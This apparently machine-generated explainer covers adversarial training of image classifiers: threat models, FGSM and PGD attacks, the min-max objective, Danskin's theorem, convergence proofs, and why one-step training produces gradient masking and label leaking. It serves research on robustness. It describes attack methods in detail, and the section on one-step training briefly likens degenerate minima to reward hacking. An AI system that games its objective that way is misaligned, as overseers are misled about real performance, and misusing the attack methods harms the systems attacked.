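# Min-max adversarial training and how its robustness is tested

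## What is adversarial training, and what threat does it answer?

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model fail. It is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ. It takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the correct label is y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning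 how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and then adjusts the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The same calculation, called backpropagation, can also compute the gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, with the weights held fixed. This input gradient has one entry per pixel value, and an attacker can use the sign of each entry to decide whether to raise or lower that value to increase the loss.

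### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label for an image and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label. The search worked on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph in one set an ostrich, although the changes were hard to see.

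Random noise does far less harm than these changes. One of their small networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, misclassified every training image after changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise about five times as large, at 0.3, caused 5% errors in the same network. Testing with random noise would therefore have missed the problem almost entirely.

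Security researchers had reached a similar result. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which Biggio, Corona and colleagues first published in 2013, used gradients to evade several common kinds of classifier, including neural networks. The researchers also varied how much the simulated attacker knew and how far it could change the input.

### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, the claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits can replace the image. The threat model should also state the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one, as when a malware author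 needs a malicious program to be labeled harmless.

For images, the attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget ε on the largest change to any pixel value, which is called the ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity") of the perturbation. Digital images commonly store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once. Other limits use the ℓ2 norm, which measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, or ℓ0, which counts how many values change.

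These budgets are only a rough measure of whether a changed image looks the same to a person. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet it can exceed any small budget, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They also doubt that the attacker is realistic, because somebody who can edit the pixels between the camera and the model could probably change the model's answer directly. They consider stickers on a road sign a more plausible danger. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is highly limited, but argue that a model which fails against such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. A model that withstands these changes may still fail against realistic attacks, so the budget is better for exposing weak models than for certifying safe ones.

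The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs, or may compute the attack on a different model and hope that it carries over (a transfer attack). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), adds "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

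Black-box attacks are more practical, since companies seldom let outsiders see a model's weights. Researchers still test mostly in the white-box setting because it allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. White-box testing also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

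Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a named attack and budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports both for a small MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. After ordinary training, the network had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but its robust accuracy was only 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 98.8%, and its robust accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

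### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

- δ is the alteration, a list of numbers that the attacker adds to the image, one for each pixel value.
- S is the set of alterations that the threat model allows. With an ℓ∞ budget it contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, which makes it a box centred on the image.
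- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered image. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that so small a change cannot turn a cat into a truck.
- "max over δ in S" picks the allowed alteration that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. This search is the inner maximisation, and it amounts to attacking the model.
- E is the average over images and their labels.
- "min over θ" picks the weights for which that average is lowest. This is the outer minimisation, and it amounts to training.

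The whole expression is called the min-max objective, or saddle-point objective. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed alteration can change the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses, including methods not yet invented. This guarantee holds only if the loss computed as the worst case is the true maximum.

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. For example, a classifier with three inputs and weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) predicts +1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 otherwise. The input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) has the label +1 and a weighted sum of 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. This sum is the margin, and the prediction is correct as long as the margin stays above zero.

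An attacker with budget ε wants the margin as low as possible. The first weight is positive, so the attacker lowers the first input by ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε. The second weight is negative, so raising the second input by ε reduces the margin by another ε, and lowering the third by ε reduces it by 0.5ε. No other change within the box lowers the margin further, so the worst margin is 0.6 − 3.5ε, where 3.5 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights (their ℓ1 norm, ‖w‖₁). The table gives the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), at three budgets.

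| Budget ε | Worst input | Worst margin | Logistic loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.437 | right |
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.576 | right |
| 0.2 | (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.744 | wrong |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds these worst inputs in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as

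x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1. In the example the input gradient is about −0.354 times w, or (−0.71, 0.35, −0.18). Its signs are (−1, +1, −1), exactly the moves that the attacker worked out by hand. The factor in front of w changes from place to place in the box, but for the label +1 it is always negative, so the signs never change and a single full-sized step ends at the worst corner.

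The outer minimisation can reduce this worst-case loss by choosing different weights. A classifier with weights (2, 0, 0) gives the same input the same margin of 0.6 and the same ordinary loss, so ordinary training on this example would not favour either classifier. But the absolute values of the second classifier's weights sum to only 2, so at ε = 0.2 its worst margin is 0.2 and its prediction is still right. Its worst-case loss is 0.598 instead of 0.744, so the min-max objective favours it. For linear models the training problem is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global one. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses that structure to solve the problem much faster than deep learning methods would.

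Small changes can do more damage when a model has many inputs than in the example with three. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst alteration shifts the weighted sum by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays tiny. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so if the average weight size is 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can shift the sum by 0.96. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, so most of its effect cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier of this type to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

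### Why one step can miss the worst case

FGSM approximates a deep network's loss near the image as linear, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ. The alteration that maximises this approximation within the box is ε · sign(∇ₓL). If the loss surface curves inside the box, the true maximum may be elsewhere. For example, if the loss rises as one pixel moves by up to 0.05 and then falls, a single step of 0.1 overshoots the peak.

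Researchers partly disagree about how linear real networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and the success of FGSM was part of their evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by computing where a network is exactly linear along a line through an image. The image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM can still fool an undefended network, because the loss only has to rise far enough to do that. Finding the *worst* alteration is much harder. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, usually gets closer, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the global maximum either.

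### From Wald to 2017

Planning for the worst case is much older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace their objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published work in 1945 on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Researchers in robust optimisation later developed the idea for problems with unreliable data. They specify an "uncertainty set" of values the data might take and choose the solution with the best worst-case outcome over that set. The set S in adversarial training is an uncertainty set.

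Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small network in 2013, but their search for these examples was too slow for wide use. FGSM made the idea practical because it needs only one gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples, and remarked that this could be seen as minimising the worst-case error. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, their network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. With random noise of the same size in training, the error rate stayed at 86% to 90%, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbation.

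Two papers in 2015 gave the full min-max objective for neural networks. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) derived the most damaging alteration under a linear approximation for several norms, with FGSM as the ℓ∞ case. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) started from robust optimisation and alternated one step on the image to raise the loss with one step on the weights to lower it. They did not attempt an exact inner maximisation because they judged it intractable.

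The objective was not new when Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, but they examined whether its inner maximisation could be solved. They ran PGD from many random starting points, found that it kept reaching similar loss values, and concluded that the problem was tractable in practice. They then trained larger networks against PGD instead of a single-step attack, and tested them with many-step attacks. Earlier tests had been weak. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing with FGSM alone. As Mądry and colleagues noted, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey. No classifier can reach 70% accuracy on identical grey images, so a simple attack stronger than FGSM existed.

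### Testing is the same problem again

To measure a model's true robust accuracy, a tester has to find the worst allowed alteration of each test image. This is the same inner maximisation problem as in training, and it is usually intractable to solve exactly for a deep network. Any particular attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack changes the model's answer, the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example within the budget.

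A search for adversarial inputs can easily miss them, as the linear example shows. At ε = 0.2 the box around the input has eight corners, and the classifier is wrong at only one of them, (0.1, 0.4, 0.2). A tester who tried only the other seven would have found no errors. For an image with 3,072 values, the box has 2^3,072 corners, and the tester relies on gradients to choose among them. If those gradients are misleading, a problem researchers call gradient masking, a fragile model can look robust.

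Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that *no* attack works. They reported in 2019 that most papers proposing a defence were soon shown to be incorrect. A network's measured robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues tested the same trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against attacks with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The last figure is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy at that budget, since a better attack could still lower the measured accuracy.

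## How is the min-max problem solved, and does the method do what the theory says?

Adversarial training alternates between the two halves of the min-max objective. Each step runs an attack on a small batch of training images, then updates the weights once on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack, and their version became standard.

### The training loop

With an ℓ∞ budget ε, one round of training on a batch goes as follows.

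1. Pick a random starting alteration δ for each image, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at x + δ.
3. Move every entry of δ by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)).
4. Project δ back inside the budget, by cutting any entry above ε down to ε and raising any entry below −ε to −ε.
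5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, average it over the batch, and move the weights a small step against it: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θL(θ, x + δ, y).

Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value has its own limits, so projection clips each entry separately (Cevher, 2024, *Mathematics of Data*). For example, a pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of size 2 take it to 107 and then to 109, which the projection clips to 108.

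Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. A batch therefore costs K + 1 passes in each direction, where ordinary training needs one. Mądry and colleagues used these settings:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Step size α | Steps K | Passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (pixels from 0 to 1) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 41 |
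| CIFAR-10 (pixels from 0 to 255) | 8 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

Many later papers try to reduce this computation, most drastically by training against a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues saved some computation by running the attack only once each time an image appeared in a batch. Training passes over the dataset many times, so each image gets a new random start on every pass anyway.

### A hundred thousand restarts

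The inner problem looks intractable in theory, because a network's loss can have many local maxima inside the box, which are points that no small move improves on. To test how much PGD's stopping point matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points per image, against both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network.

The runs ended at maxima about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between the alterations were near 90°. Yet for each image the loss at these maxima was almost the same, with no outliers, and it was much lower for the adversarially trained networks. The loss halfway between two maxima was lower than at either one, so they were separate peaks, though it was still considerably higher than at a random point.

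Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that PGD can represent all first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If no such attack finds much higher maxima than PGD, a network that resists PGD resists them all. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that isolated, much higher maxima might still exist. Random restarts are a weak way to rule them out in so many dimensions. With 100,000 starts, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands in a region that fills 0.003% of the box of allowed perturbations. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a region that covers 99% of the allowed range of each one fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the box. If PGD had to start inside such a region to reach a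 higher maximum, 100,000 starts would almost certainly have missed it.

Their own MNIST tests also suggest that one run of the attack isn't always enough to find an error. The adversarially trained network kept 93.2% accuracy against a single run of 40 steps, but 90.4% with 20 restarts per image. The extra runs therefore caused errors on about 3% of the test images that the network had classified correctly after the single run. Runs that reach similar loss values can still differ in whether the network misclassifies the image.

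A high loss also doesn't always mean an error. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* argues that maximising cross-entropy can therefore produce weak attacks. With three classes, suppose one alteration leaves the correct class with probability 0.4 and the others with 0.3 each. The classifier is still right, and the loss is 0.92. Another alteration gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so an attack that maximises the loss would select the first alteration, which causes no error.

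### Small networks collapse

Solving the min-max problem well doesn't guarantee a useful classifier, because the lowest achievable worst-case loss may still be high. Mądry and colleagues tested how this loss depends on network size by starting with a small MNIST network and repeatedly doubling it. The smallest version had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in the next. Ordinary training could make networks this small accurate, but PGD training left them predicting the same class for every image.

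This collapse can be the best a small network can do under the min-max objective. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 on every image, whatever the attacker does. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.30 by using the image, it does at least as well by ignoring it. Robust classification can require a much more complicated boundary than ordinary classification, because the boundary must separate the whole boxes around the training images rather than just the points.

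Larger networks reached lower worst-case losses. On CIFAR-10, making a PGD-trained network's layers ten times wider raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under a 20-step attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

In the adversarially trained MNIST network, only three of the 32 filters in the first layer had any effect, and each had a single non-zero weight. Together with the layer's cut-off at zero, these filters thresholded the image, which removes any small change to a dark pixel. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

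### Danskin's theorem

Step 6 of the training loop treats the altered image as fixed, but the worst alteration changes as the weights change. It isn't obvious that computing the gradient without accounting for this will lower the worst-case loss.

The justification comes from a theorem that Danskin published in 1966. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ. Suppose that the set of allowed alterations is compact (closed and bounded, as the ℓ∞ box is) and that the gradient of L with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously. Then the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h is

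φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* runs over the maximisers, the alterations that reach the highest loss. If there is only one, then φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of L at that alteration. A small shift in the alteration can be ignored because, at a maximum, it has no first-order benefit for the attacker.

The linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) illustrates this. At a budget of 0.2, its worst input was (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and its worst margin was w · x − 0.2‖w‖₁. The gradient of this margin with respect to the weights is (0.3 − 0.2, 0.2 + 0.2, 0.4 − 0.2), which equals the worst input. Holding that input fixed and differentiating the ordinary margin gives the same gradient.

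In practice, the theorem's conditions are violated in two ways. First, most networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so have a kink where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will in practice never land exactly on a kink. Second, PGD finds only local maxima. They argued that each local maximum is the highest point of some smaller region, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. But this guarantees progress only against the confined attacker, and the loss elsewhere in the box may rise.

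*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks, but it still needs at least one truly optimal alteration. The gradient at an alteration that isn't optimal can be zero, and training then stops even though the weights could still improve. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact, but defends the method because it works in practice.

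### When several alterations tie

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem. According to their corollary, *any* maximiser with a nonzero gradient gives a descent direction, meaning that a small step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false when several alterations tie for the highest loss.

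The proof makes a sign error. It takes the gradient g at one maximiser and uses Danskin's formula to show that moving along +g raises the worst-case loss at a rate of at least ‖g‖². It then infers that moving along −g lowers the worst-case loss. That inference holds for a function with an ordinary gradient, but a maximum of several functions can rise both along a direction and against it, as |θ| does at zero. Cevher's talk uses this counterexample, writing |θ| as the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step against it raises |θ|.

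Zero is already the best value of θ there, so no step could have helped. In the following example with two weights, some steps do lower the highest loss. Suppose two alterations of an image tie for the highest loss, and the gradient of the loss is a = (1, 0) at the first and b = (−2, 1) at the second. The table shows how fast each loss changes for different moves of the weights.

| Move of the weights | First loss | Second loss | Worst-case loss |
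|---|---|---|---|
| Against a: (−1, 0) | −1 | +2 | rises at rate 2 |
| Against b: (2, −1) | +2 | −5 | rises at rate 2 |
| Against their average: (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 | rises at rate 0.5 |
| Against (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | falls at rate 0.1 |

The standard method would use a or b, depending on which alteration PGD finds, and either choice makes the worst case worse. Because a and b point more than 90° apart, a step that uses only one of them helps with one alteration and hurts with the other. Averaging the two doesn't help either. But the vector (0.1, 0.3) does give a good direction. It equals 0.7a + 0.3b, the shortest weighted average of the two gradients.

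Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It computes several adversarial examples and looks for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi uses a finite set of M examples in place of the infinite set of possible maximisers.

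### How much the error matters

Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties may be common. Mądry's restart experiment found maxima that were far apart and had almost equal losses, and Cevher reports the same pattern as evidence that the best alteration is typically not unique. A near-tie can cause the same problem when the learning rate is large enough. If the first loss in the example starts 0.01 above the second, a step against a of any length up to 0.005 lowers the worst case. A longer step raises the worst case, because the second loss ends up above the first loss's starting value.

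However, distant alterations are harmful only if they produce conflicting gradients with respect to the *weights*, which can't be determined from the distances between images.

Training can make progress overall even when single steps raise the worst-case loss. Suppose that the gradients a and b stay constant, that the attack always returns the alteration with the higher current loss, and that it starts with the first. With a learning rate of η, the first step raises the worst-case loss by 2η. The attack then switches to the second alteration, and the next step lowers that loss. After ten steps, seven against a and three against b, both losses are η lower than at the start. By alternating, training has combined the two gradients in the same 0.7 and 0.3 proportions as the good direction.

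Subgradient methods generally work this way. They follow any one of the tied gradients and allow steps in the wrong direction. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* that such a method converges under certain smoothness conditions. Their rule permits any weighting of the tied gradients, including all the weight on one. So the corollary is wrong about individual steps, but standard training doesn't need it to hold for every step.

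The experimental results are mixed. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that on CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. These networks used smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and had no BatchNorm, a common layer that rescales signals using the statistics of each batch. On networks with both ReLU and BatchNorm, PGD training still did better, and the theory doesn't explain why. Mądry and colleagues also saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training, although they measured it with the same kind of attack they trained against. The flaw in the corollary therefore undermines the original explanation of why PGD training works more than it undermines the method itself.

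### Why "saddle point" is a loose name

Strictly speaking, a saddle point is a pair of weights and alterations at which neither side can gain by moving alone. When the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the alteration, the order of moves doesn't matter, because the minimum of the maximum equals the maximum of the minimum. Fiez and colleagues point out that this equality doesn't hold in general without both conditions, and deep networks meet neither.

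For example, let the loss be (θ − δ)², where θ is the model's weight and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. The best weight is θ = 0, where the worst-case loss is 1. If the attacker had to move first, θ could be set equal to δ and the loss would be 0. Because these two losses differ, there is no saddle point. When δ = 1, the best reply is θ = 1, but the attacker can then switch to δ = −1 and raise the loss to 4. If each side always makes its best reply to the other's last move, θ jumps between 1 and −1 forever. If training changes θ in small steps instead, θ hovers near 0.

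*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proved that alternating best replies may fail to converge even for a linear classifier. The game has a unique saddle point, which is provably robust, but the procedure can miss it. Adversarial training only needs to find weights with a low worst-case loss, whether or not a saddle point exists.

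### What the convergence results prove

No general guarantee is likely for deep networks. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that it is PPAD-hard to find a *local* min-max point, where neither side can gain to first order by a small move. PPAD-hard means at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Earlier proofs needed constraints that tie the two sides' choices together, but this one holds when each side has its own box (a fixed range for each variable), as the attacker does in adversarial training. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) gives a related hardness result for just two dimensions.

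These results concern worst-case smooth functions, and the losses of real networks may be easier. The results still explain why positive results need extra assumptions. For example, many algorithms converge in polynomial time if the inner problem is concave, but it isn't concave for an image classifier.

Fiez and colleagues avoided this difficulty by changing the problem, replacing the perfect attacker with the algorithm the attacker actually runs. If the algorithm's output varies smoothly with the weights, gradient descent on the weights reaches an approximately stationary point, where no small change to the weights would help much. Reaching accuracy τ takes on the order of 1/τ⁴ gradient computations. The attacker also restarts after each weight update, which prevents the endless cycling common when both sides keep adjusting from where they left off.

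Their method adds a term that standard training leaves out, which accounts for how the attack's output shifts as the weights change. In an MNIST experiment with ten attack steps, networks trained with this term were more robust than those trained without it. But the experiment used gradient ascent without projection. The theory doesn't cover the PGD that most people use, because projection makes the attack's output change too abruptly. The guarantee also applies only to the loss under the chosen attack.

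In *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis*, Gu and Guo (2021) approximated training by a random process in continuous time. Under their assumptions, the distribution of the weights converges exponentially fast. Their equations suggest that training yields robustness because the attack steps, to first order, add a penalty on large input gradients, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the image. Their training loop differs somewhat from standard practice because it starts each attack from the unaltered image and uses the gradient itself rather than its sign. Convergence of the weight distribution also doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss.

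Guarantees for the whole procedure exist only for much simpler problems. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora bounded the number of training steps for two-layer networks of any width, but they assumed data that a straight boundary can separate and gave the attacker a different loss to maximise.

The theory is more complete for linear classifiers, where the inner problem has an exact solution. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) proved that if a linear classifier can separate the data even after the worst alterations, gradient descent with any constant learning rate converges to the direction with the largest robust margin, meaning the boundary as far as possible from all the altered inputs. Earlier proofs required learning rates that shrink exponentially with the number of values in each input.

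Convergence to this direction can be extremely slow. The bound on the remaining error shrinks like ln ln t / ln t after t steps. This expression equals about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice give a two-point dataset on which the error shrinks at that rate. The loss falls roughly as 1/t on any given dataset, but no single bound covers all datasets. For any budget and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice can construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed positive value after that many steps and goes up again infinitely often.

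## Why does training against a one-step attack fail?

Training against a single FGSM step instead of seven-step PGD cuts the passes per batch from eight to two. The resulting network often resists only the attack used in training, and a many-step attack within the same perturbation budget can make it misclassify every image.

### Two ways to lower the loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to the quantity that one-step training minimises. In place of the worst-case loss, it uses the loss at one altered image:

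min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ₁, y) ], where δ₁ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The alteration δ₁ depends on the weights, because the attack uses the network's own gradient. Training can therefore lower this loss either by making the network resist attack or by spoiling the attack. A flexible enough network has at least two very different global minima:

- Robust minimum: L(θ, x + δ₁, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0
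- Degenerate minimum: L(θ, x + δ₁, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose an image has one pixel and the budget is 0.1. Network A has a loss of 0.2 at the worst allowed alteration, and FGSM reaches it. Network B has a loss of 0.06 on the unaltered image, 0.05 when the pixel rises by 0.1, and 3 when it falls by 0.1. A tiny bump in B's loss makes the gradient positive at the unaltered image, so FGSM raises the pixel and gets a loss of 0.05. B therefore scores better than A on the one-step objective, even though lowering the pixel by 0.1 reduces the probability of the correct class to 5%.

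Training against a one-step attack can reach a degenerate minimum, where the loss is low only because the attack is weak. Tramèr and colleagues relate this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. A linear classifier has no such minimum, because the one-step attack FGSM finds its exact worst case.

The argument shows that degenerate solutions exist and score well, but not that training will reach one. The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, so no term in it directly rewards a weaker attack. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks learn these solutions.

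### The evidence on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, with a budget of 16/256.

An attack's approximation ratio is its loss divided by the loss that a many-step attack reaches on the same images. For the one-step attack, the ratio was 19% on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so a flatter loss surface does not explain the drop. The one-step and many-step alterations pointed in less similar directions on the trained network, with a cosine of 0.02 instead of 0.13, where 1 means the same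 direction and 0 means a right angle.

The table shows how often each network misclassified images under different attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | After one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One-step examples computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

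After training against a one-step attack, a network made more errors on one-step examples computed on a different network (36.3%) than on those computed on itself (26.6%). A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transferred one, so the network's own gradient was misleading. Testing with only the white-box one-step attack therefore made the training seem to have almost solved the problem.

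The last row of the table is an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed to get away from the misleading gradient. It first moves every pixel value by α in a random direction, and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step from the new point x′:

x′ = x + α · sign(random normal noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

With α = ε/2, this attack computes only one gradient, but it raised the trained network's error to 64.8%. It beat the attack with two gradient steps on that network, although the two-step attack worked better on the ordinary network. A random first step therefore helped the attacker more than a first step along the trained network's gradient.

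Examples computed on the trained network were also less effective against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had only learned to resist normal one-step examples, the examples computed on it should have remained effective against other networks.

### More accurate under attack than without it

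Mądry and colleagues found a more extreme case on CIFAR-10. Their wide network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255 correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images, but its accuracy against PGD was 0.0%. Accuracy under the random-step attack was still 95.0%, so that attack did not expose the problem here. But FGSM examples from an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture reduced accuracy to 53.7%.

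Kurakin and colleagues had seen a network do better on attacked ImageNet images than on clean ones, an odd result they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its alteration, so the alteration carries information about the label. In the linear case, for example, FGSM subtracts ε · sign(w) from every image labelled +1 and adds it to every image labelled −1. A deep network that learns to recognise such patterns can identify the label without using the rest of the image.

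Kurakin and colleagues reported that label leaking vanished with attacks that do not use the correct label, and they recommended using the network's predicted label instead. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking even without correct labels. Small steps in the gradient direction slightly lowered the loss of networks trained on one-step examples, so the attack made the images easier to classify.

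Leaked labels cannot explain every failure of one-step training. The ImageNet attack used the least likely class instead of the correct label, and Tramèr and colleagues used predicted labels in their MNIST experiments. One MNIST network's approximation ratio still fell from 17% to 0%. In a network that stayed close to linear, the ratio fell from 49% to 16% rather than to 0%, which fits the idea that the degenerate minimum depends on curvature.

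### Attacks borrowed from other networks

Training against a one-step attack may fail because the attack is computed on the network being trained. One possible remedy is ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed. It takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights. For each batch, it randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones as the source. Changing the current network's weights cannot weaken examples from a fixed network.

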